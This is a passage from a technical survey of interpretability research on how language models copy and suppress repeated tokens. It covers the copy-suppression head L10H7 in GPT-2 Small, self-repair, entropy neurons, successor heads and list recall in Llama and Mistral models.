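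Zhang and colleagues then restored omitted heads at 63 combinations of head and position. On new sentences, the expanded circuit reproduced 75% of the model's mistakes, up from 14%, while its agreement with the model's correct choices fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Circuits with random additions of similar structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the mistakes, so the choice of heads mattered.

Some of the missing information came from the object being given. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 mistakes that the larger circuit newly reproduced and replaced what the added heads had read from the object word, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. When they held the inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects how well the model inhibits the repeated name, although it has no role in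 the simple algorithm. The researchers don't know which property of the object matters.

The circuit can also depend on the order of the names. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) analyses GPT-2 Small using learned features and largely agrees with the groups of heads that Wang and colleagues found, but reports subtle differences between "John and Mary" and "Mary and John". In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. GPT-2's circuits fell into clusters that depended heavily on the order of the names, while those of Pythia-160M, an openly released model of similar size, depended more on small changes in wording. Averaging over many templates, as the original study did, can merge several such circuits into one.

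### Larger and newer models

GPT-2 Small dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that all the components of GPT-2 Small's circuit also appear in the larger GPT-2 Medium, with minor differences. The paper also examines a task about coloured objects, and concludes that part of the circuit is a general routine for copying one option from a list.

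There is stronger evidence that other model families share GPT-2 Small's flow of information than that they share its heads. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) covers three sizes of GPT-2 as well as LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In each model, it isolated a small part of the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name and another at the final word. A measure of how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones fell close to chance when both parts were removed (at most 0.55, where chance is 0.5). In GPT-2 Small, removing the part at the second mention was enough. In the other five models, removing either part alone left the measure at 0.72 or higher, although removing a larger part at one position was enough in some of them. GPT-2 Small detects the duplicate at the second mention and inhibits it at the final word, but the result doesn't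 show that the newer models do so with similar heads.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied Pythia models of 160 million to 1 billion parameters, which favour the repeated name early in training and the right name by the end. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, replacing the residual stream at the second mention reduced the average logit difference from 3.79 to −0.33. Random noise had the same effect as values from another sentence, so the intervention shows that the position matters but not what information it holds. Dahiya and Blondin also identified a head that attends to the repeated name and directly lowers its logit. GPT-2 Small's inhibition heads work mainly by redirecting attention, so two models may give the same answer through different mechanisms.

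Circuits don't always transfer between versions of the task within one model either. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote seven variants of the task, including one with three people. They searched for a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested each circuit on the other variants. Of 21 pairs, three transferred in both directions, 14 in only one, and four in neither. A one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism contains the other or that the two partly overlap. All three models had at least one pair that failed in both directions, so these failures aren't limited to GPT-2. None of these studies tested a model released after 2024.

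### From built sentences to ordinary text

Hand-built sentences suit interventions because researchers can change one name, keep everything else fixed, and know which answer is correct. This let Wang and colleagues separate the position of a name from its identity. But the sentences test only one use of each head, and a label such as "name-moving head" describes that use. The same head may do something else on most of the text the model processes.

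Wang and colleagues also tested the heads outside the task, on repeated sequences of random tokens. Most of the name-moving and backup heads raised the logit of the correct next token, and the negative heads lowered it. This suggests that their roles in copying and suppression are broader than handling names. One duplicate-token head showed no such pattern on random tokens. In the web text they inspected, it attended strongly to the current token, and also to an earlier copy when the token was a repeated name.

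The negative heads are the clearest example of how a narrow test can mislead. These sentences are designed so that the copied name is correct, so a head that lowers that name's logit looks like a defect. In ordinary text, the token that earlier layers are about to copy is often wrong, and the same head can reduce the model's loss by suppressing it.

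## Weights and ablations on ordinary text: the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small

*Copy Suppression*, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, studies the earlier of GPT-2 Small's two negative heads on ordinary text. The head is called L10H7, for layer 10, head 7. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so it is in the eleventh of the model's twelve layers. The researchers claim that it has one main role on all kinds of text, which they call copy suppression. The experiments measure prediction and involve no instructions, so here the head "should" suppress a token only if doing so improves the model's probabilities.

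### How the head suppresses a copied word

On the proverb "All's fair in love and war", copy suppression has three steps:

1. **Prior copying.** When the model has read "All's fair in love and", its earlier layers predict "love" as the next word. The logit lens shows this prediction in the residual stream just before L10H7.
2. **Attention.** L10H7 forms its query at "and" from a residual stream that contains this prediction. The query matches the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
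3. **Suppression.** The head's OV part turns what it reads at "love" into a vector that points away from the unembedding direction of "love". This lowers the logit of "love", and the softmax gives the lost probability to other words, including "war".

L10H7 searches the context for the token the model is about to predict, rather than for the current token as an induction head does.

McDougall and colleagues first mean-ablated L10H7 on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and sampled from the 5% of places where this raised the loss most. These places accounted for half of the head's total benefit. A case counted as copy suppression if one of the ten tokens that the model predicted most strongly before the head acted was in the context, was among the two tokens that the head attended to most, and was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Of the sampled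 cases, 80% qualified, but these were the head's most helpful moments, so the figure can't be generalised to all of its behaviour. In one case, a sentence about Adobe users included "picked easy-to-guess passwords", and the head lowered the logit of "Adobe" at the point where "passwords" came next. In another, the text read "stopped cocaine and alcohol", and the head lowered the logit of "cocaine" where "alcohol" came next.

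The head's overall benefit is small. Removing its direct contribution to the logits raised the average loss by about 0.010 nats, from roughly 3.03. Removing its influence on later components raised the loss by only 0.0016, so the researchers focused on the direct contribution.

### Evidence from the weights

A head's weights show what it is set up to do for any token, not just what it does on some example texts. The OV and QK parts of L10H7 are fixed matrices, so McDougall and colleagues could test each part on all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary without running the model on any text.

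They represented each token in the context by its "effective embedding", E, which is the output of GPT-2's first MLP layer when given that token alone. Other researchers had found that later parts of GPT-2 Small often rely on this output more than on the original embedding. For the OV part, they calculated the matrix W_U W_OV E, where W_U is the unembedding. Each column gives the logits that the head would add if it attended only to one token. In 84.70% of columns, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell most, and in 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%. In real text, when L10H7 placed more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

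The QK part determines where the head attends. The researchers set the query to a single token's unembedding vector, as though the residual stream contained only a prediction of that token, and compared it with the effective embeddings of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The best match was the predicted token itself in 95.72% of cases. This comparison is demanding because a real context contains far fewer competing tokens.

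A simpler explanation would be that L10H7 only matches similar vectors, since GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. If so, the head would attend to copies of the *current* token. When McDougall and colleagues used the current token's effective embedding as the query, the match was much less exact, which supports the idea that the head attends to copies of predicted tokens. But the test uses artificial inputs, and a real query contains much more than one prediction.

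### How much of the head copy suppression explains

If copy suppression really is the head's main role, researchers should be able to delete everything else the head does without changing the model's predictions much. McDougall and colleagues built an ablation to test this, which they call copy suppression-preserving ablation, or CSPA. CSPA restricts the vectors that the head adds from earlier tokens in two ways:

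- It keeps the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at that point, according to the logit lens. It replaces the others with averages.
- From each remaining vector, it keeps only the component along the unembedding direction of the token it came from, and only if that component lowers the token's logit.

In the proverb, this leaves the effect of "love" on the logit of "love" and removes almost everything else.

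The researchers compared CSPA with mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect. They measured how far each one moved the model's predictions using the KL divergence, Σ π(t) log(π(t)/π′(t)), where π is the original distribution over next tokens, π′ is the distribution after the ablation, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. They averaged it over OpenWebText, which gave D_CSPA for their ablation and D_MA for mean ablation, and defined the share of the head's effect explained as

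1 − (D_CSPA / D_MA).

The share would be 0% if CSPA did as much damage as removing the head, and 100% if it did none. It was 76.9% overall and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where mean ablation changed the predictions most.

Other choices of measure and method give very different numbers:

| What the researchers restricted | Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens the head reads from, and what it writes | KL divergence | 76.9% |
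| Only what it writes | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Only which tokens it reads from | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Which tokens it reads from, and what it writes | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Which tokens it reads from, and what it writes | Average absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention, recalculated from predicted tokens alone | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with adjustments for related words and for each token | KL divergence | 61% |

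The 45% for absolute changes in loss is a serious weakness. KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens, but the loss depends on whichever token comes next. If the head raises the correct token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the loss falls by 0.69 nats while the KL divergence changes by less than 0.0002. CSPA discards many effects of this kind because it keeps only what the head does to strongly predicted tokens. The 82% for the average change in loss is higher partly because cases where CSPA does too well can offset cases where it does too badly, which can't happen with absolute changes. Even for absolute changes, CSPA explained 73.3% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, so it fails mainly where the head has small effects.

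CSPA is also a lenient test. It explained more than 50% of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although none scored as high as L10H7. A score of 76.9% is therefore less distinctive than it sounds, since a head with a different role could reach 50%.

McDougall and colleagues were surprised to find that L10H7 worsens predictions on almost as many tokens as it improves them on. But even ideal suppression can do harm in half of all cases and still help on average. If a copied token is right half the time but has a probability of 0.8, lowering that probability to the ideal 0.5 raises the loss by 0.47 nats when the token is right and reduces it by 0.92 when it is wrong. Most other heads in the last three layers also worsen predictions on more than a quarter of tokens.

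### What decides when the head suppresses, and how strongly

The last two rows of the table concern a larger gap. CSPA doesn't require the explanation to predict how strong the suppression is. It selects which earlier tokens may contribute but leaves the head's actual attention to them unchanged, so the strength always comes from the real model. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain precisely when, or how much, copy suppression is active in different contexts.

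They did try to derive the attention. They recalculated the head's attention score for each earlier token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding direction, the part that directly predicts the token. This explained just 25% of the head's effect, and many of the worst failures involved proper nouns and similar words. They then let each token's score also draw on predictions of related word forms, and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. This raised the share to 61%, but the fitted values describe how readily the head suppresses each token without explaining why.

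After these adjustments, the results still differed substantially from the real model's in 57 of 6,000 test cases. In 39 of those 57, the head attended most to a capitalised word. The researchers take this as a sign that their method missed some copy suppression, not that the head was doing a different job. In the repeated-name task, the part of the query outside the correct name's unembedding direction contributed slightly more to the head's attention than the part along it. The researchers don't know what information the part outside that direction contains.

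The reported experiments don't show whether L10H7 distinguishes helpful copying from harmful copying. A name such as "Noriega" that is about to recur in a news story meets the same first condition as "love" in the proverb, because earlier layers predict it and it is already in the context. But to predict well, GPT-2 needs to suppress the name much less than "love". L10H7 might respond to this difference, using information that the researchers haven't identified. Or it might suppress both about equally and reduce the loss only because GPT-2's earlier layers copy too confidently on average.

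### Function words and related forms

The head does distinguish between some kinds of words. Many of the tokens it fails to suppress are function words, such as "of", "that", "their", "the" and "to". If "the" behaves like "except" in Church's figures, an earlier "the" hardly changes the chance of another, so there may be little excess copying to correct.

L10H7 also suppresses related forms of the words it attends to, even if those forms are not in the text. In 42% of the cases where it attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form of the attended one. The two can differ in capitalisation, number or a leading space, or they can share a root, as "drive" and "driver" do. After "America's private prisons", for example, the head suppressed "prison" as well as "prisons".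 Related forms have similar vectors inside the model, but McDougall and colleagues found the similarity too low to explain the whole effect.

They suggest the name "semantic copy suppression", but the rules they tested cover forms of the same word, not synonyms, so the evidence doesn't show that the head would suppress "jail" after "prison". Semantic copy suppression may still explain part of the head's effect that CSPA doesn't capture, because CSPA removes any suppression of a related form that doesn't lie along the attended token's own direction.

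### Why the same head opposes induction

Copy suppression could explain anti-induction heads without requiring the heads themselves to match patterns. In a text of the form A B … A, an induction head predicts B. Because B is now predicted and already appears in the context, a later copy-suppressing head attends to it and lowers its logit.

To test this, McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several families of models on how much they opposed the correct token in repeated random sequences and how much they opposed the correct name in sentences about John and Mary. The two scores were strongly correlated among heads with positive scores on both, and L10H7 ranked first on each in GPT-2 Small. Random tokens have nothing to do with names, so the correlation is good evidence that neither behaviour is specific to its task. It is weaker evidence that every anti-induction head suppresses copies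 by the same mechanism, because the scores measure effects on logits and the correlation covers only heads that oppose both answers. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) also treats L10H7's anti-induction effect as a sign that its role extends beyond opposing false statements.

### Self-repair

Copy suppression helps to explain why later components compensated when Wang and colleagues removed the name-moving heads, an effect called self-repair. When the head that copies a word is removed, L10H7 has no prediction to suppress, so it stops lowering that word's logit.

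To measure this effect, McDougall and colleagues removed the same heads. For each later component c, they compared its contribution to the logit difference before the removal, x_c, with its contribution afterwards, y_c. The component's share of the self-repair is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i),

where the sum runs over all later components. The two negative heads together accounted for 39%. When the researchers replaced what these heads received from the name-moving heads, the negative heads attended almost equally to both names, so their compensation really does depend on the copying that comes before them.

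Backup heads respond to copying in the opposite way, attending less to a name while the name-moving heads are copying it. They seem to depend little on the prediction of the name, since removing it from their input barely changed their behaviour in most cases. Copy suppression therefore explains part of the self-repair in one narrow task.

Self-repair is less consistent on ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) removed individual heads from several models and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded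 the head's original contribution.

Part of self-repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor S, proportional to the vector's length, before unembedding. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls and the remaining logits grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this contributes around 30% of self-repair on average, but advise treating the number as a rough indication. The effect doesn't require any component to respond to the ablation, and they warn that more of what looks like self-repair could also be a by-product of ablation.

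Researchers have also found something close to copy suppression in MLP layers, where individual neurons partly cancel the output of earlier components. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this cancellation, but they varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. L10H7 is much easier to study because a single head does the same thing across so much text.

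### Why such heads might form

Training adjusts every part of the model to reduce the loss, so it could in principle have weakened the copying heads instead of producing a later head to oppose them. McDougall and colleagues don't know why it produced negative heads. They discuss three possible reasons, which they call speculative.

The heads may reduce overconfidence. Raising a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss by only 0.009 nats if the token is correct. If it is wrong, the same change cuts the probability left for all other tokens to a tenth and raises the loss by about 2.3 nats. A head that prevents such extreme predictions would therefore be useful. Consistent with this, most attention heads in GPT-2 Small lower the entropy of the output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, while L10H7 raises it more than any other head. L10H7 also stands out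 for lowering a measure of overconfidence based on the gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy. (The paper also says that removing the head's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This contradicts the previous result and probably has the direction reversed.) The researchers point out that better calibration could be a side effect of the head and not the reason it formed.

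A second possibility is that the heads correct naive copying. Because content words come in bursts, early layers may learn to repeat them too readily. L10H7's behaviour on the proverb fits this explanation, as does the lack of suppression for most function words. If the explanation is right, copying should appear in training before suppression does. Dahiya and Blondin found that order for repeated names in Pythia models, but a head that forms later did not necessarily form to correct copying.

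The third theory is that negative heads could correct for GPT-2's use of the same matrix to encode and unembed tokens. Each position's residual stream starts as the encoding of its own token, so with a shared matrix the model begins by predicting that the current token will immediately repeat. Negative heads could cancel that prediction. The strongest examples that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 Small and similar models from Stanford, all of which share the matrix. But weaker ones exist in Pythia models, which have separate matrices, so sharing cannot be necessary. The Pythia models were also trained without dropout, so their negative heads can't have developed to compensate for parts of the network being randomly switched off during training.

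These theories are hard to tell apart. Function words fit all three, because their unembedding vectors in GPT-2 Small are unusually short, which would weaken both confident predictions and immediate repeats. The first two theories also overlap, since copying too readily is a form of overconfidence, but they differ on whether the problem is specific to copied tokens. L10H7 suppresses tokens already in the context, which favours the narrower theory as a description of what the head does now. It may have first formed for a different reason, and its suppression of related word forms, for instance, could have developed later.

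*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a complication in much simpler models, where a copying head and a copy-suppressing head work side by side. The suppressing head cannot receive the copying head's output, so it cannot be responding to a mistake already in the residual stream. It seems instead to slightly adjust the dominant copying head's output. Training can therefore divide copying between two opposing heads without one first making an error that the other corrects, at least in models that only sort lists.

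### Neurons that lower confidence during repetition

L10H7 lowers the logits of particular tokens. A model can also reduce its confidence across all tokens, as GPT-2 Small does when text repeats. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how certain neurons in the last MLP layer, called entropy neurons, do this.

The unembedding maps a few directions in the residual stream, about a dozen of 768 in GPT-2 Small, to almost zero. Entropy neurons write mostly along these directions, so they add hardly anything to any token's logit. But they make the residual vector longer, so layer normalisation divides it by a larger S, which shrinks all the differences between logits by the same factor. If two tokens' logits differ by 4, for example, the first token is about 55 times as likely as the second. Increasing S by half reduces the difference to 2.7 and the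 ratio to about 14. The order of the tokens stays nearly the same, so the most likely token rarely changes, whereas L10H7 can change it.

To see what these neurons do during copying, Stolfo and colleagues took 100 passages of web text, each 100 tokens long, and repeated each one to make a 200-token sequence. In the second half, GPT-2 Small became much more confident and accurate, and the activity of four of the six entropy neurons they studied changed substantially. They then capped each neuron's activity at its first-half average. For the most influential neuron, this cut the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain. Naturally occurring repetition in web text gave consistent results.

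The neuron responds to induction heads. Forcing three of these heads to attend only to the first token, which disables them, reduced the neuron's activity almost to its level in the first half. One of the three heads accounted for most of the drop.

On web text in general, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's best guess is right but prevents very large losses when a confident guess is wrong. Wang and colleagues suggested that negative heads hedge in this way. The neuron does the most harm in exact repetitions, where the copied token is always right and any reduction in its probability makes prediction worse. Its benefit must come from texts in which a repeated beginning leads to a different ending.

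The experiment on repeated text used GPT-2 Small, but entropy neurons also exist in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, although their effects vary between models. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether these neurons limit copying in other models. They used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", where a model can copy "Italy" or recall "France", and replaced the neurons' activity with its average.

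The effect was real but small. In Phi-1.5, removing entropy neurons turned 2.5% of the answers that had been neither the copied word nor the remembered one into copies, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Of the answers that had come from memory, only 0.4% became copies, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons hold back copying in favour of remembered knowledge, but in Phi-1.5 the neurons mostly held it back in favour of some third answer. The largest shift towards copying they report was 6.2%, in Llama-3-8B. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the total number of changed answers differed less clearly from the results for random neurons.

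### Signs of copy suppression in other models

McDougall and colleagues repeated their test of the QK weights on every head in GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that most clearly attended to predicted tokens were among the three that most strongly opposed the right name in the repeated-name task, so the combination found in L10H7 also occurs outside GPT-2 Small. They found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, up to one they list as having 6 billion parameters. They did not work out the mechanism in these larger models.

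The 2024 published version of *Copy Suppression* adds the Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Both models contain heads that suppress copied tokens on web text, but each of these heads affects the logits much less than L10H7 does in GPT-2 Small. Some of these heads do not oppose induction on random tokens, which suggests more specialised roles. On sentences with a repeated name, the researchers no longer saw a division between heads that promote the right name and heads that oppose it.

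They infer that larger models spread suppression over more heads. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) is consistent with this. It reports that most attention heads in the models it covers, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both promote some tokens and suppress others. If so, searching for one dedicated head will miss much of the suppression in a large model, and removing any single head will reveal little of it.

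Related evidence comes from Gemma 3, a family of open models that Google released in 2025. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies five attention heads in the 12-billion-parameter version that help lower the original answer's probability when a question contains a negation. Restoring these heads' outputs to what they had been without the negation undid 21.4% of the shift in preference between the original answer and the alternative, while restoring random heads undid 2.1% on average. In the 4-billion-parameter version, restoring a different set of five heads undid 29.5% of the shift, compared with 12.0% for random heads. Attention heads in a recent model can thus suppress an answer that the model would otherwise give. But in this experiment a negation makes the original answer wrong, whereas L10H7 opposes predicted tokens that have already appeared in the text,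 even without such a cue.

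## Intervention studies of lists: repeating the format but not the items

In a sentence about John and Mary, the model has to suppress one name once. In a list, it has to suppress the earlier items at every new entry while copying the separators, numbering style and grammatical form.

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* uses the example prompt "List the name of three cities from China:". Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral AI, answers with Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou on three numbered lines. The table shows this answer from the end of the second entry onward, treating each name, number, full stop and line break as one token.

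| Token just written | What followed it earlier | What should come next |
|---|---|---|
| "Shanghai" | Nothing, but a line break followed "Beijing" | A line break |
| Line break | "1", then "2" | "3" |
| "3" | Nothing, but a full stop followed "1" and "2" | A full stop |
| Full stop | "Beijing", then "Shanghai" | "Guangzhou" or another Chinese city |
| "Guangzhou" | Nothing, but a line break followed the other cities | The end of the answer |

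An exact A B … A rule, which predicts that a repeated token will be followed by whatever followed it before, does badly on these lists. It finds matches only after the line break and the full stop, where it promotes numbers and cities that the list has already used. It finds no match after a new number or city, which is where the format should repeat. To copy the format, the model has to treat "3" as another number and "Shanghai" as another city, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku matched partly on meaning in the Aunt Sally text.

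Both senses of "should" agree in this example, since the user wants three different cities and people who write such lists rarely name a city twice. Neither sense favours suppressing everything that has already appeared, so penalties on all repeated tokens can damage lists.

### Numbers that advance

A model that suppresses "2" in a numbered list still needs a way to produce "3". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe attention heads that do this. When a successor head attends to "2", it raises the logit of "3", and when it attends to "Monday", it raises the logit of "Tuesday".

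To find these heads, the researchers calculated the logits that each head would add if it attended to a single token. They used tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including months, letters and numbers up to 200. A head qualifies if, for more than half of the tokens, it adds more to the logit of the next term than to that of any other term in the sequence, including the attended token. Such heads exist in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models, though GPT-2 Large has none. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head scored eight times as high as the second-best.

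That head relies partly on features that encode the last digit of a token's place in its sequence. "2", "32" and "February" share one of these features. When Gould and colleagues subtracted the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head favoured "eighth". Such edits worked much less well when they moved a token backwards, because the head favours later terms over earlier ones. That bias is useful in a numbered list, where the numbers already used are the earlier ones. Only differences between logits matter, so favouring later numbers can put "1" and "2" at a disadvantage whether or not they have appeared.

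Gould and colleagues then collected 64 passages with numbered or lettered lists from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. In each, they mean-ablated the direct contribution of one head at a time. In all 64 passages, removing the successor head lowered the correct token's logit more than removing any other head. They present this as evidence that the head is necessary for such lists, but the test only ranks the heads and doesn't show how often the model would get the number wrong without this one. The definition of a successor head also covers only what the head writes, not where it attends. In the list of Chinese cities, a successor head that attended to "1" would promote a second "2", so something still has to direct it to the latest number.

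The same head sometimes copies earlier tokens. In one version of the ablation, on random text from the Pile, succession accounted for 33% of the reduction in loss due to the head, and copying accounted for 11%.

### Recalling every city, then suppressing the used ones

The cities themselves come from the model's memory. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia considered two ways a model could avoid repeating them. It could redirect attention so that it never promotes a used answer, as GPT-2 Small does with "Mary", or it could promote every answer it knows and then suppress the used ones. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three kinds of list and kept only the cases where all three answers were correct.

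| Requested list | Subjects | Correct lists, Llama | Correct lists, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cities in a country | 168 | 122 | 116 |
| Three songs by an artist | 2,077 | 261 | 206 |
| Three films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 | 965 |

Strict marking explains some of the low numbers for songs and films, since a title had to match the database exactly.

The results fit the second route. At the third entry of the Chinese list, it would work as follows:

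1. In the middle layers, attention carries information about "China" to the last position, which raises the logit of "China" itself.
2. From the middle layers onwards, MLP layers use this information to raise the logits of all three cities, including the two already listed. The earlier answers also help with this recall.
3. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to "Beijing" and "Shanghai" lowers the logits of those two cities.
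4. MLP layers at about the same depth lower them further.
5. In the last few layers, attention and MLP layers raise the answers again, especially the unused one, and "Guangzhou" comes out on top.

Yan and Jia established the order of events by applying the logit lens to the output of each attention and MLP layer. To find out which words in the prompt caused each effect, they developed two further methods. The first, which they call Token Lens, isolates what one attention layer reads from a chosen word:

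a = W_O · concat_h(Σ_j p_hj v_hj).

Here p_hj is head h's attention weight from the last position to token j, v_hj is the head's value vector at that token, and the sum runs over the tokens of the chosen word. The results from all heads are concatenated and multiplied by the layer's output matrix W_O. Unembedding the vector a gives the word's effect on each logit. In the late layers, attention to an earlier answer lowered that answer's logit.

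Token Lens doesn't work for MLP layers, which can't read other positions, so Yan and Jia used attention knockout for these. They set the attention from the last position to a chosen word to zero in every layer, then compared the MLP layers' outputs with and without that attention. Access to an earlier answer made the late MLP layers suppress that answer and promote the new ones. Yan and Jia suggest that the model reuses earlier work, because it had already promoted all the cities when choosing the first.

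Yan and Jia also measured how much the model depends on the subject and the earlier answers. They added noise to one or the other, which disrupts the prediction, and then restored the original activations of selected components. At its peak, restoration raised the probability of the correct next answer by around 0.55 or more in both cases. The effect is large, but it doesn't isolate suppression. Earlier answers also help the model recall new ones, so adding noise to them could reduce the probability of "Guangzhou" without making "Beijing" any more likely. A more direct test would remove attention to "Beijing" and count how often the model names it again. Yan and Jia's knockout experiments are similar, but they measured changes in MLP outputs, not repeated answers. They also used only correct lists, which leaves out the cases in which suppression failed.

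The published version of *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* reports the same mechanism across two models, three datasets and several prompt templates. Late suppression makes sense for lists recalled from memory, because if MLP layers promote "Beijing" when the prompt mentions China, directing attention away from the earlier "Beijing" would not remove that promotion.

### Lists whose items are in the prompt

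When every candidate answer is already in the prompt, a model can select the right one just by redirecting attention. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) gave GPT-2 Small a "laundry list" task, in which the text lists some objects, repeats all but one, and the model must supply the missing one. The inhibition heads from the repeated-name circuit steer a name-moving head's attention away from the objects mentioned twice.

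To study how these heads pass information, Merullo and colleagues split each inhibition head's OV matrix into 64 parts, each writing along a single direction. On sentences with a repeated name, removing the part that best matched the name-moving head's input usually reduced that head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%. They then replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a vector along that part's direction. By changing the vector's size and sign, they could steer the name-moving head away from either the first name or the second, regardless of what the names were. The signal therefore identifies a position in the list, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that position matters more than the name itself.

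For longer lists, the model represents these places in a three-dimensional part of the residual stream. As the list grows, the places crowd together and accuracy falls. Interventions on this mechanism often improved accuracy by more than 20%, so the crowding at least partly causes the errors.

A model can also get through a list by finding the successor of the latest item, with no need to mark items as used. Programmers who write in Python often describe a function's arguments in a block of text called a docstring, in the same order as in the function's definition. Suppose the definition lists the arguments "load, size, files, last" and the docstring has described "load" and "size". Each description begins with the word "param", and after the next "param" the model should write "files". Researchers traced how a four-layer transformer without MLP layers does this:

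1. In the definition, one head carries "size" to the comma after it, and a head in the next layer carries it on to "files". The position of "files" now holds the name that came before it.
2. In the docstring, an induction head at the new "param" attends to the name that followed the previous "param", and copies "size" to the current position.
3. Two heads in the last layer use "size" to find "files" in the definition and copy it.

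This is the induction rule with an extra step. The head that carries "size" to the comma is also the induction head in the second step, so one head can have different functions in the same prompt.

The model predicted the right argument about 75% of the time on simple docstrings. It could also have done this by counting lines, or by crossing out the described names and taking the first one left. To exclude these shortcuts, the researchers added names to the definition and left them out of the docstring. Accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 17% for guessing. Eight heads on their own reached 42%, and adding three more raised this to 58%. The researchers were fairly sure that the model also counts lines on simple docstrings, but they didn't establish whether it crosses out names. Removing two other heads from the full model raised its accuracy from 56% to 72%. One of these reminded the researchers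 of GPT-2 Small's negative heads, but they didn't study it further.

### Are these the heads that suppress copies in running text?

The late suppression of "Beijing" closely resembles the effect of L10H7, the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small. "Beijing" is in the context and earlier layers have raised its logit, so a head of that kind would lower it even without a mechanism specific to lists. Attention does the same to "China", raising its logit in the middle layers and lowering it from about layer 28, although "China" was never an entry in the list. Yan and Jia interpret this as preventing a wrong answer, but a general copy-suppressing head would have the same effect.

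This resemblance doesn't show that the same heads are involved. Yan and Jia mention copy-suppressing heads only as a hypothesis, and Token Lens combines all the heads in a layer. In a separate analysis, they classified a head as promoting if it gave the subject or any answer a logit more than one standard deviation above its layer's average, and as suppressing if it gave any of them a logit more than one standard deviation below. Heads that often promoted these tokens also tended to suppress them often, while most heads did neither very often. Yan and Jia infer that recall and suppression may not be independent. But a head with larger outputs would cross both thresholds more often, so the correlation is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

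Two experiments would help settle the question. Researchers could remove the heads that most strongly suppress cities already used and measure the effect on ordinary text. They could also erase the prediction of "Beijing" from the residual stream just before layer 28. If the heads then stopped attending to the earlier "Beijing", they would be responding to the prediction, as L10H7 does, but if they continued to lower its logit, the cause would be something else, such as its place in the list. Dahiya and Blondin looked for copying followed by suppression in other tasks and model families, but they say these checks test only for the pattern, not whether the same heads produce it.

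### When an item should appear again

Some lists repeat their items. A server log may record "OK" on a hundred consecutive lines, a chorus returns word for word, and a column of yes-or-no answers has only two possible entries. A model that suppressed every used item would predict such text much worse. The studies of cities, numbered lists and docstrings don't include such cases, so they can't show whether suppression weakens when repetition is likely.

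The closest test uses lists in which repeating one item makes sense. In *France or Spain or Germany or France*, Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) told participants, for example, that Lucas would move either to "France or Germany" when he was young or to "Italy or France" when he was older. Participants then completed Lucas's summary, "I will relocate to France or Germany or Italy or". Of 119 people, 72.3% wrote the repeated country. In one control, the first sentence said only that Lucas kept thinking about visiting France, Germany and Italy, "but especially France". Of 117 people given controls of this kind, 28.2% repeated the country.

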